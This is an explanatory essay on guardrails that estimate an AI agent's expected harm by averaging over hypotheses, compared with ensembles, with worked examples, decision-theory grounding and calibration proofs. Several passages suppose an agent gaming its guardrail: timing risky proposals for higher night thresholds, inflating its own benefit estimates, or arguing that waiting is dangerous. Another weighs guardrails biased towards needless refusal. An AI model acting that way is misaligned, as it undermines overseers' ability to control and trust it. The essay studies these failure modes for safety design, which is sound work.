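# Estimating Expected Harm from a Posterior over Hypotheses, Compared with Ensembles of Models

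## Overconfident forecasts about unfamiliar actions

A single trained model often gives very confident answers about situations that its training never covered. Engineers therefore turn to two other ways for an AI system to judge whether an action is dangerous when its training data leave the answer open. One is to estimate expected harm from a posterior. The system considers many hypotheses, each a complete candidate account of how the world behaves, and averages the probability of harm under each one, with more weight on the hypotheses that its data and starting assumptions support. This method is Bayesian, which means it treats a probability as a measure of how plausible something is given the available information. Its usual practical rival is an ensemble, a handful of separately trained models whose predictions the system averages.

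In a hypothetical case, a company lets an AI agent administer its computer systems, with a guardrail that blocks an action or refers it to a person when its estimated probability of harm exceeds 1 per cent. The company trained a neural network to make this estimate, using a log of 10,000 past actions. Employees had labelled 300 of them harmful, and all 300 deleted files that had no other copy. The agent then proposes to replace the encryption key of an archive and discard the old key. Nothing like this appears in the log. The command deletes no files, and the network estimates a 0.25 per cent probability of harm. The guardrail therefore allows the action, and the archive becomes permanently unreadable.

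The network fits the whole log, but so do many other functions. One assigns a high probability of harm to deleting uncopied files. Another assigns a high probability to anything that leaves people without access to their data. The two agree on all 10,000 logged actions, because deletion was the only way anyone in the log lost data, but they disagree completely about the key. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. Since both functions match the labels equally well, which function training produces depends on the random starting weights, the order of the examples and the kinds of pattern that such networks learn easily.

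Classifiers have no built-in tendency to give a probability near 0.5 when the input is unfamiliar. A typical classifier computes a score and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a score of −6 becomes 0.0025. The score depends on the features that separated the classes in training. In this example, the action deletes nothing, which lowers the score regardless of what else the action does. The score can also keep growing in magnitude as features move beyond the range of the data. If some feature of a new action is far larger than anything in the log and takes the score to −12, the probability falls to about six in a million, although no example supports the extra confidence.

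*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) reproduced this pattern in small experiments, testing six classification methods on three synthetic datasets whose true probabilities were known. All six methods gave reasonably accurate probabilities for inputs that resembled the training data. None of the four that use neural networks, including an ordinary ensemble, became consistently less certain as the inputs moved away from that data. Three toy datasets are weak evidence about large systems, and the researchers warn against generalising from them. But the result shows that, even in a simple setting, good behaviour on familiar inputs does not guarantee good behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

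### Hypotheses and their weights

The Bayesian remedy is to keep all the functions that fit, and to keep track of how much each deserves to count. The weight that a hypothesis has before anyone looks at the data is its prior. A common choice favours simple hypotheses: if a hypothesis takes L bits to write down in some fixed language, its prior is proportional to 2^(−L), so that every additional bit halves the weight. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the data that in fact turned up. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the weight after the data:

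P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(D | H)

Here H is a hypothesis, D is the data, and ∝ means "proportional to". We then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Three hypotheses about the company's log illustrate the formula. Under the deletion hypothesis, harm comes from deleting uncopied files. Under the access hypothesis, harm comes from any loss of access to data. Under the chance hypothesis, every action has a 3 per cent probability of harm. Suppose that the deletion and access hypotheses each assign a probability of 0.9975 to the correct label of every logged action. Each then has a likelihood about 10^574 times that of the chance hypothesis, whose posterior becomes negligible. But the deletion and access hypotheses have equal likelihoods, so the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors. If that ratio starts at 7 to 3, it stays at 7 to 3 even after another million log entries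 of the same sort.

For the encryption key, the deletion hypothesis gives a harm probability of 0.0025 and the access hypothesis gives 0.9975. With posterior weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the average is 0.30, far above the guardrail's limit, so the guardrail sends the action to a person, as the method promises. But the 0.30 comes almost entirely from the prior, not from any observed frequency. If the access hypothesis had taken ten more bits to write down than the deletion hypothesis, its weight would have been about one in a thousand, the average would have been about 0.0035, and the guardrail would have allowed the action.

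A single trained network supplies only a point estimate, the prediction of one hypothesis. Grefsrud and colleagues describe ordinary training as a search for the peak of the posterior, which gives no information about how widely the other good solutions vary. An ensemble recovers some of that information. The company could train a "deep ensemble" of five neural networks from different random starts and average their outputs. If two of the five learn the access function, the average is 0.40 and the disagreement is visible. If all five learn the deletion function, the ensemble repeats the original mistake.

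The key replacement is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in the training data. Inputs can be out-of-distribution to different degrees and in different respects. Here, the command may look ordinary as text even though its effect on the company is entirely new.

### Scoring a forecast

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the actions it gives a 0.10 probability of harm turn out to be harmful. A classifier is overconfident if its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies are.

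When there is almost no data, calibration and caution conflict. Suppose that the company has replaced a key once before and no harm followed. A forecaster who reports the observed frequency of harm, 0 out of 1, gives a probability of zero, with no uncertainty. A Bayesian forecaster who started with every possible harm rate equally plausible gives 1/3. Grefsrud and colleagues give the general formula (s + α)/(N + 2α) for the estimate after s harms in N trials, where α measures how strongly the prior pulls the estimate towards one half. The Bayesian forecaster's 1/3 corresponds to α = 1, while α = 10 gives about 0.48. After a thousand harmless trials the choice of α hardly matters, and α = 1 gives about 0.001. Only α = 0 is unbiased, meaning that its estimates equal the true frequency on average over repeated experiments. A forecaster who wants to avoid extreme confidence after one trial therefore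 has to accept some bias, which Grefsrud and colleagues regard as desirable where data are scarce.

Researchers compare methods with a few standard measures, and three of them carry most of the evidence on this subject.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and many papers call the measure the negative log-likelihood. If the key replacement proves harmful, the forecast of 0.0025 scores 5.99 and the forecast of 0.30 scores 1.20. If it proves harmless, the scores are 0.0025 and 0.36. The measure therefore penalises caution as well as overconfidence. Over many such unfamiliar actions, the forecast of 0.30 has the better average score if more than about 7 per cent of them do harm.

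The expected calibration error measures calibration directly. One sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. If 100 actions receive a harm probability of 0.10 and 25 of them do harm, the gap is 0.15. If 300 others receive 0.50 and 150 do harm, the gap is zero, and the error over all 400 is 0.0375. A classifier that gives every action the overall rate of harm has no calibration error, but it cannot distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Grefsrud and colleagues also point out that familiar inputs dominate calibration measures taken over a whole test set. Ten unfamiliar actions, all harmful and all rated at 0.0025, raise the error by at most 0.001 in a test set of 10,000. The measure is informative about unfamiliar actions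 only when the experimenter computes it on those actions alone.

The remaining measure is how well a system detects unfamiliar actions. A system might estimate a poor harm probability for an unfamiliar action but still assign it a high uncertainty. Researchers test for this by mixing familiar and unfamiliar inputs and computing the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, if three familiar actions have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones have 0.5 and 0.7, the unfamiliar action has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar action, so the AUROC is 0.83.

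A high AUROC is less impressive than it sounds, because uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different things. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes this criticism of a family of detection methods, and argues that larger models, more data and better representations of uncertainty don't fix the mismatch. A familiar action can have an uncertain outcome, like a software update that has broken the same server half the time. Every reasonable hypothesis can also agree about an unfamiliar action, like smashing a type of storage device that the company has only just bought. The harm probability matters most for a guardrail, so the log score on unfamiliar actions is a more direct test than AUROC, and detection is at best a useful warning.

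### Bengio's proposal and its recasting

Current interest in posteriors as a safety device owes much to Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a founder of modern deep learning. In a December 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, he looked for quantitative safety guarantees based on Bayesian posteriors. He set out the idea as a research programme in February 2024, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He worries there that a very capable AI might be confidently wrong about whether an action is catastrophic. He traces this danger to common training methods, which tend to settle on one hypothesis and ignore others that fit equally well, because the training objective does not require keeping them.

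More data of the same kind may not fix this. Bengio draws on the theory of causation, in which several causal accounts can fit even an infinite supply of passive observations. In a server log, for example, restarts and outages might tend to fall on the same days. Perhaps restarts cause outages, or perhaps outages prompt the staff to restart the servers. Both accounts can predict this pattern, but they differ on what happens when an AI agent restarts a healthy server. Any agent that acts faces this problem to some degree, because its own interventions may be missing from the data.

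Bengio's alternative is an AI that represents a large set of hypotheses and weights them by their posterior. The hypotheses could be computer programs, with a prior that favours short descriptions, and they would also cover the meaning of "harm". Bengio does not want people to label examples of harm, as the employees did in the invented case, because a system could too easily fit the examples and miss the concept. He wants the AI to consider every plausible interpretation of harm, given everything that people have written, perhaps after a democratic process has described in ordinary language the kind of harm to avoid. The AI would decline any action that would cause major harm under at least one plausible hypothesis. An exact calculation is infeasible, so he proposes training large neural networks to approximate it, and hopes that the safety guarantee will tighten as computing power grows.

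Bengio and his collaborators have since developed the programme more formally. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) studies a guardrail that rejects an action when its probability of violating an unknown safety constraint is too high. The developer need not write the constraint down, but the guardrail still needs data that carry information about harm, and the paper leaves the problem of generating such data to later research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea central to a larger design called Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

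In a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers exchange ideas, one reader objected that an AI would be paralysed and useless if it refused every action that any plausible hypothesis condemned. Another commenter replied with a more modest reading of the proposal, which seemed the charitable one. The AI would compute E[harm | action], the expected harm of an action under the posterior, and either use it to choose actions or pause and ask a person when it was too high. On this reading, the method estimates harm and should not be described as ruling it out, and it is designed to avoid overconfidence where the training data do not determine the answer. The commenter later added that the method would probably do no better in practice than ensembling, reasoning that an ensemble already amounts to a few draws from the posterior.

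Describing the result as an estimate rather than a guarantee makes it easier to test. A guarantee depends on its assumptions, and hardly anyone can check the assumptions of a guarantee about all possible hypotheses. Researchers can compare two estimates by scoring both on the same unfamiliar inputs. The commenter's version therefore raises two answerable questions. When is the posterior estimate of harm trustworthy, given that it may rest largely on the prior for a truly new action? And does it beat an ensemble that uses the same amount of computing? The amounts must match because training five networks takes about five times as much computing as training one, and any method may look good beside a rival that used a fifth as much.

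## Calculating expected harm and choosing an action

A guardrail that uses a posterior goes through the same steps for every proposed action. It updates the weights of its hypotheses on the data and averages their harm probabilities, as in the encryption-key example. It then multiplies by the severity of the harm and compares the result with the expected cost of the alternatives, such as asking a person. As a formula, the expected harm is:

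E[harm | a, D] = Σ_h P(h | D) × E[harm | a, h]

Here a is the action, D is the data, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h. E stands for expected value, an average weighted by probability. If the harm either happens or doesn't, and causes a fixed loss L when it does, the expected harm is L times the average probability of harm.

Suppose that the company's agent proposes to install an update on the server that holds its backups, and that the harm in question is losing them. Four hypotheses remain plausible:

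| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: such updates almost never cause trouble | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 2% |
| Glitch: they occasionally corrupt backups | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 7% |
| Compatibility: this type of server handles them badly | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.0080 | 28% |
| Format: the update usually makes old backups unreadable | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0180 | 63% |
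| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0287 | 100% |

The expected probability of harm is 0.0287, almost 29 times the 0.001 given by the most probable hypothesis, the routine one. The format hypothesis has a weight of only 0.02 but accounts for 63 per cent of the total.

Severity belongs inside the sum because the hypotheses may disagree about the harm's severity as well as its probability. If losing the backups is a harm of 1,000 units under every hypothesis, the expected harm is 28.7 units. If it is a harm of 5,000 units under the format hypothesis, the expected harm is 100.7. Multiplying the average probability by the average severity would give only 31, because the loss is both most likely and most severe under the format hypothesis.

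A realistic system has far too many hypotheses to list. It can instead draw n of them at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight, and take a plain average:

E[harm | a, D] ≈ (1/n) × Σ_i E[harm | a, h_i]

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces an exact sum with random samples. Gutmann (2025) calls it the empirical risk in *Notes (Decision making)*, course notes from the University of Edinburgh. It converges slowly when an improbable hypothesis accounts for most of the harm. In the example, the standard error is about 0.013 with 100 draws, nearly half the quantity being estimated, and about 0.004 with 1,000 draws.

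### When to ask a person

Suppose that losing the backups costs 1,000 units under every hypothesis, that asking a person costs 20, and that the person always decides correctly. If p is the probability of harm, acting costs p × 1,000 on average and asking costs 20. The guardrail should therefore refer the action when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

where c is the cost of referral. The threshold here is 20/1,000, or 0.02. The posterior gives an expected loss of 28.7, so the guardrail refers the update. The best single hypothesis gives an expected loss of 1, so a guardrail that relied on it would let the update through. If the posterior weights are right, that mistake costs 8.7 units on average each time such a case comes up.

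Statisticians call this kind of rule Chow's rule, after work published in 1970 on classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold the probability falls on, not its exact value. A guardrail that refers at 0.0287 would also refer at 0.2, so mistaking one for the other wouldn't change the action. But near the threshold, small differences in weight can change it. If half the weight of the format hypothesis moved to the routine one, the estimate would fall to 0.0197 and the guardrail would allow the update.

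The threshold for blocking an action outright is different. Suppose that wrongly blocking a harmless update costs the company 50 units. At a harm probability of 0.0287, blocking has an expected cost of 48.6, compared with 28.7 for allowing the update and 20 for asking. If nobody is available to ask, the guardrail should allow the update. The textbook chapter *Bayesian reports* derives the general rule for choosing between two options from the costs of the two possible errors. Under that rule, the guardrail should block rather than allow only when p exceeds 50/(50 + 1,000), or about 0.048, so a guardrail that blocks everything above its referral threshold is too strict.

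Someone has to supply the costs used in the calculation. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculated the cost of review as the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly rate, then chose the threshold that worked best on held-out examples. This works because moderation systems make enough mistakes to provide those examples. A company that has never lost its backups has no examples of that loss, so its threshold depends on its own estimate of what the loss would cost.

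People also make mistakes, which raises the threshold for asking. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses a language model that can hand its task to a stronger but fallible model. If the helper goes wrong with probability e in any case it receives, the expected loss from referral is c + eL and the threshold rises to c/L + e. An error rate of 1 per cent would raise the company's threshold to 0.03, and the guardrail should then allow the update. But this formula is too pessimistic for a reviewer who only approves or stops what the agent proposes, because failing to spot danger matters only when the action is dangerous. If the reviewer misses one harmful action in ten, the threshold rises only to about 0.022, and asking remains worthwhile as long as the reviewer misses fewer than about three in ten.

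The company can also gather evidence before deciding. Suppose it can try the update on a disposable copy of the server, where the same four hypotheses apply. The trial is useful because its result can change the decision, even though the harm probability averaged over the possible results stays at 0.0287. Shaikh makes the same point about a model deciding whether to continue with its task. A harmless trial lowers the weight of the format hypothesis from 0.02 to about 0.002 and the estimated probability of harm to 0.012, so the update can go ahead. A harmful trial raises the estimate to 0.59. Trying the update first reduces the expected cost from 20 to about 12.3 units, so the trial is worth running if it costs less than about 7.7 units.

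Language models don't reliably apply a threshold based on expected harm unless someone trains or prompts them to. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or refer it. GPT-5-mini referred half its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick did so at 92 per cent, and a model's size did not predict its threshold. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as a referral and let it reason for longer, its share of correct decisions rose from 64.7 to 87.1 per cent.

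They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model to write out the expected-cost calculation, after which it decided correctly in almost every case. When they withheld the accuracy figure, the model generated a made-up one, and its score fell to about 84 per cent. Comparing costs is easy to teach or to write into ordinary code, and most of the difficulty is in estimating the probability used in the comparison.

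### The basis in decision theory

The rule follows from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Its best-known foundation is Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry explains in detail. Savage considers a person who ranks possible acts without knowing which of several states the world is in. He proves that if the ranking satisfies six axioms, it is as if the person assigned a probability P to each state s and a utility u to each outcome, and ranked every act f by the sum

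U(f) = Σ_s u(f(s)) × P(s)

One axiom requires the ranking to be complete and consistent, so that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires the person to ignore any state in which the two acts being compared lead to the same outcome.

The guardrail's calculation uses hypotheses in place of Savage's states. In Savage's theory, an act and a state together determine the outcome, but the glitch hypothesis gives only a probability of harm, 0.01. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes how later philosophers, including David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, let each state assign probabilities to outcomes instead. If harm is counted as negative utility, this change turns Savage's sum into the formula for expected harm.

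The formula uses P(h | D), the weight of a hypothesis given the data, and assumes that the choice of action provides no further evidence about which hypothesis is true. This assumption could fail if the agent has information that the guardrail lacks. For example, an agent might propose the update only because it has noticed a fault in the server, which would make the proposal evidence about the server. The guardrail can account for this by adding the proposal to the data before it calculates the weights.

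Savage's theorem supports averaging once the weights are set, but it doesn't determine them. A person who gives the format hypothesis a weight of 0.0002 can satisfy all six axioms as well as one who gives it 0.02, but only the second will refer the update. Philosophers also dispute expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists four main challenges, two of which, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion, matter directly for a guardrail. If nobody can say whether the format hypothesis deserves a weight of 0.01 or 0.02, the estimate could lie on either side of the threshold. A cautious company might also want to give bad outcomes more influence than an average does, for example by acting on the plausible hypothesis that predicts the most harm.

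### What the calculation should count

Under Savage's theory, a person choosing an action should weigh everything that matters, including benefits. Safety researchers usually propose a narrower criterion. For example, the guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design evaluates an action only by its risk of harm.

The narrower rule ignores benefits, so nobody has to estimate them, which helps because the agent proposing the action may be a poor source of estimates. If the guardrail accepted the agent's estimate of a loss of 5,000 units from blocking the update, instead of 50, the threshold for blocking would rise from 0.048 to 0.83. Ignoring benefits prevents this, but it also means rejecting some actions that are worth their risk. It would be safer to get the estimated losses from errors from the company than from the agent.

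Designers must also decide whether to treat harm as a matter of degree. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* treats it as a yes-or-no event, which lets designers use whatever definition of harm they prefer and makes forecasts easy to score against what happened. But a single probability of harm cannot distinguish losing one day's backups from losing all of them. To make that distinction, a designer can define several events of different severity, each with its own threshold, or give each outcome a numerical loss.

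Those numbers have to measure how much worse one outcome is than another, not just rank them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone decides whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If getting wet scores 0, carrying the umbrella 5 and staying dry without it 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected score, 5 against 4. If the scores are 2, 4 and 8, leaving it at home has the higher expected score, 4.4 against 4, although the outcomes are in the same order. A guardrail that rates harm as "minor", "serious" or "severe" therefore can't calculate an expected harm until someone decides how many minor harms are as bad as a severe one.

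The threshold can be fixed or vary with the situation. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost of rejection that differs from case to case, and the same reasoning applies to referrals. If asking at night means waking an engineer, which counts as 60 units, the threshold rises to 0.06 and the update goes ahead. If the server holds the only copy of the company's accounts, and losing it counts as 10,000 units, the daytime threshold falls to 0.002. Varying the threshold avoids wasted referrals, but an agent that had learned to get its proposals approved might exploit this by saving the risky ones for the night.

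With either sort of threshold, risk can build up over many actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* simulates an agent that takes up to 25 actions in a row, with any harm ending the run. If each action has a 10 per cent probability of harm, the probability of harm during a full run is about 93 per cent. In the simulation, a guardrail that used the posterior average prevented all harm when its threshold was low, but harm was frequent at higher thresholds. When a single harm is irreversible, the threshold for each action has to reflect how many actions the agent will take.

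### The harm of doing nothing

A rule that counts only the harm an action might do is biased towards inaction, because it ignores the harm that inaction might do. Suppose that the backup server has a security flaw, that the update repairs it, and that leaving the flaw in place carries a 5 per cent probability of losing the backups anyway. Refusing the update then has an expected harm of 50, compared with 28.7 for installing it. A guardrail that blocks any action with a harm probability above 0.02 would block the update, even though installing it has the lower expected harm. Such a guardrail would also fail the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, because it would always block pulling the lever.

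Philosophers have found a similar problem in rules for people. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that, given plausible assumptions about the long-run effects of everyday actions, ordinary moral constraints against doing harm imply that people should try to do as little as possible. The reply they find most promising is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to do good with a focus on the long term. A guardrail with a threshold avoids complete paralysis because it ignores small risks, but it still treats doing harm as worse than allowing it.

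The obvious correction is to calculate the expected harm of doing nothing under the same posterior and subtract it. The update then has an excess harm of 28.7 − 50, or −21.3, and goes ahead. This requires a second forecast of what will happen without the action, and that forecast may be as uncertain as the first. An agent could also abuse this correction by arguing that waiting is dangerous.

Defenders of harm-only rules reply that a bias towards inaction is tolerable where delay does little harm. An AI system too hesitant to take over a burning aircraft could still do valuable work on new medicines or on safer successors to itself, where a refusal only causes delay. The example supports this. If the 5 per cent risk from the security flaw is spread over a year, waiting a day for a person's answer adds about 0.14 units of expected harm, which hardly changes the decision. But if attackers are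 already at work and the whole risk comes before anyone can respond, asking has a total expected harm of 70 units, and the guardrail should install the update at once.

The reply is convincing for research and most office work, but less so for systems that already run hospitals or power grids, where no option is reliably harmless. It also depends on developers tolerating the refusals. If a system seldom does anything useful, its developer has an incentive to keep raising the threshold until it does.

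*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if a language model can produce any text, and no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the safety policy, then a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof does not show how often these unnecessary refusals would happen in practice, but the paper points out that a guardrail can create risk through what it blocks, even if it stops everything unsafe.

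The current design from LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation, withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated risk of harm too much compared with inaction. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this assumes withholding is the conservative choice. They say the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining carries its own risks, and a guardrail on an agent's actions needs a conservative default to fall back on. Stopping won't always be a conservative default, because a server halfway through an update may be at greater risk than one that has finished it or never started.

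## When averaging over hypotheses prevents overconfidence

Comparing an estimate with a threshold protects the company only if the estimate is roughly right. Averaging over a posterior makes the estimate right on average if the true hypothesis is a random draw from the prior and the likelihood correctly describes how that hypothesis produces data. The estimate is then calibrated on any question, including questions about actions unlike any in the data.

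The proof is short. Nature draws a hypothesis h from the prior and uses it to generate both the data D and the outcome Y of a new action a, where Y is 1 if harm follows and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster sees D and a, and reports q, the posterior average of the harm probability. This average equals P(Y = 1 | D, a), which is how often harm follows across all the worlds in which nature produces this data and this action. Now gather every combination of data and action for which the forecaster reports the same number r. Harm follows with frequency r within each combination, so it follows with frequency r in the whole collection:

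P(Y = 1 | q = r) = E[P(Y = 1 | D, a) | q = r] = E[q | q = r] = r

The result holds even if the new action is unlike the old ones, as long as whoever picks it knows nothing about h beyond what can be inferred from D. It would fail if an agent knew which dangerous actions the forecaster underrates and proposed only those.

*Bayesian Classification and Regression with High Dimensional Features* (2007) includes a version of this proof and notes that the average is over parameters drawn from the prior as well as over data. To simulate this, a computer draws a million harm rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulates one action at each rate, and keeps the runs in which the action did no harm. The average harm rate in those runs is about 1/3, which matches the Bayesian forecaster's estimate from a flat prior after one harmless key replacement. *Bayes factors and posterior estimation* (2022) also uses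 repeated draws, and adds that the average matches the estimate only if the parameters are really generated from the prior. If the computer draws its harm rates between 0.8 and 1 instead, the average after one harmless action is 0.87, while a forecaster with the flat prior still estimates 1/3.

The company has only one world, which was not drawn from the guardrail's prior. Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian, whose probabilities are consistent with one another, expects to be well calibrated in the long run. He thought this had destructive implications for the theory, since a forecaster who is sure of being calibrated cannot take seriously the possibility of being miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) showed that, for any forecasting scheme, one can describe a world in which it is miscalibrated, such as one where the chance of rain is 80 per cent on exactly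 the days when the scheme gives 30 per cent.

### Two rules that fit the same data

The choice between the deletion and access hypotheses can be stated generally using two features, A and B. In every past case, A and B were either both present or both absent, and harm followed whenever they were present. The rules "harm if A" and "harm if B" therefore both fit the data perfectly. For a new action with B but not A, the first rule gives a harm probability of 0 and the second gives 1.

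The posterior odds again equal the prior odds, no matter how many cases we observe in which A and B coincide. Equal priors give a harm probability of 0.5, and prior odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the A rule give 0.01. A single network that has settled on one of the rules gives a harm probability of nearly 0 or nearly 1.

The log scores show what each forecast costs if the two rules are in fact equally likely to be true:

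| Forecaster | Probability of harm | Score if harm follows | Score if no harm follows | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior with equal priors | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Posterior with a 99:1 prior for the A rule | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 2.31 |
| Single network that learned the A rule | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 3.45 |

Averaging with a bad prior does a little better than not averaging, but most of the benefit comes from the prior. If the prior favours short descriptions, a difference of less than seven bits in length is enough to produce a 99:1 prior, and the choice of language for describing the hypotheses could easily create that difference.

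Even with the right prior, the forecast of 0.5 is calibrated only in a weak sense. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed when a coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated. A forecaster who learns every outcome before making the next forecast always expects to be. Without that feedback, the forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they are independent. The cases with B but not A are not independent, since either all of them do harm or none do. If the agent proposes a thousand of them before anyone learns a result, the guardrail estimates 0.5 each time, but the observed frequency of harm is either 0 or 1.

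Feedback changes this quickly. Suppose each rule gives harm a probability of 0.9 when its feature is present and 0.1 when it is absent. Starting from the 99:1 prior, one harmful case with B but not A raises the weight of the B rule from 0.01 to 0.08, a second raises it to 0.45, and a third to 0.88. A wrong prior can therefore be corrected with little data, but only if the data include cases where the rules make different predictions.

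### Wrong priors and missing hypotheses

Many researchers use default priors that they don't actually believe. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, examine this habit in psychology. Its defenders say that enough data will swamp the prior, or that analysts can rerun the calculation with several priors and see whether the conclusion changes. Neither defence helps with the two rules, because the data never favour one over the other, and changing the prior from 99:1 to 1:99 changes the answer from 0.01 to 0.99. Rerunning the calculation does at least show that the answer depends on the prior, but it doesn't show which prior to use.

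Liu and colleagues also draw on a 2019 result called the false confidence theorem. If the truth is one fixed value, any prior that spreads its weight over several values is strictly speaking wrong, and there is always some false statement to which the posterior will often give a high probability. Such statements can be artificial. For example, when the true harm rate is 0.05, it is false that the rate differs from 0.05 by more than a tiny amount, yet a spread-out posterior will give that statement a probability close to 1. Guardrails seldom depend on statements like this, so the company should be less concerned about the theorem than methodologists are.

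Their remedy is to widen Bayesian intervals until they contain the truth at the stated rate, whatever the truth is. This guarantee still requires a correct likelihood. It is also uninformative away from the data, where an interval for the probability of harm has to run from 0 to 1 to be valid under either of the two rules.

A posterior can also concentrate on a false hypothesis when none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose a guardrail has two hypotheses about a type of update, one that it does harm 1 per cent of the time and the other that it does harm 10 per cent of the time. The true rate is 3 per cent. With equal priors, the first estimate is 0.055. After 1,000 updates, 30 of them harmful, the odds are about 14 billion to one in favour of the 1 per cent hypothesis, and the estimate is 0.01. The guardrail now lets these updates through because its threshold for referral is 0.02, and more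 data of the same kind will only increase the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would expose the error, since 30 updates were harmful and a 1 per cent rate predicts 10, but nobody can make that check for harms that no training label reveals.

No real prior is exactly right, so it matters whether averaging still helps with an ordinary default one. In medicine it does, at least for familiar cases. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, compared two ways of getting a patient's risk from a logistic regression, a standard model that adds up weighted features and converts the score to a probability. The usual "plug-in" prediction uses the single best set of weights. The alternative averages the predicted risk over the posterior, which pulls it towards 0.5, and pulls hardest where the score is most uncertain. If the score has mean μ and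 standard deviation σ, a common approximation is

average probability ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−s)), with s = μ / √(1 + πσ²/8)

A score of −6 with no uncertainty gives 0.0025, as it did for the company's network. With σ = 4 it gives about 0.10.

Sadatsafavi and Riley fitted models to small samples from a trial of 40,830 heart-attack patients and predicted who would die within 30 days. They measured net benefit, which rewards treating patients who need it and penalises unnecessary treatment. With 250 patients, no prior preference for small weights and a treatment threshold of 2 per cent, the plug-in model did worse than treating everyone. The posterior average did better than treating everyone, and plug-in predictions would have needed about 520 patients to match it. The gain was smaller with priors that already favour small weights, and it nearly vanished with 1,000 patients. The test patients came from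 the same trial, so the study is good evidence that averaging helps when data are scarce, but it does not show whether averaging helps with new kinds of cases.

### Picking the action that looks safest

An agent may generate many candidate actions and propose the one with the lowest estimated harm. This creates overconfidence even if no individual estimate is biased. Suppose an agent considers 100 actions, each with a true harm probability of 0.05, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of 100 such errors is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations below zero. The action that looks safest therefore has an estimated harm probability of about 0.05 − 2.5 × 0.02 = 0, although its true harm probability is still 0.05.

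Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations, and Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes about two standard deviations for thirty options. The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly the best. In their *Correction to* the original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised their figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 for true values two apart.

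Auctions have a similar problem called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the choice need not be bad. In the example, all 100 actions are equally harmful, so the agent loses nothing by picking the one it did. The mistake is to believe the estimate, and a guardrail that compares the estimate with a threshold relies on it.

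Exact posterior means prevent overconfidence about the chosen action if the prior is correct. Let V be everything the agent knows, and let m be each action's posterior mean harm given V. The agent picks the action with the lowest m. Since V alone determines this choice, learning which action was chosen adds no information. The chosen action's expected harm given V is therefore its m, so the expected disappointment (actual harm minus m) is zero.

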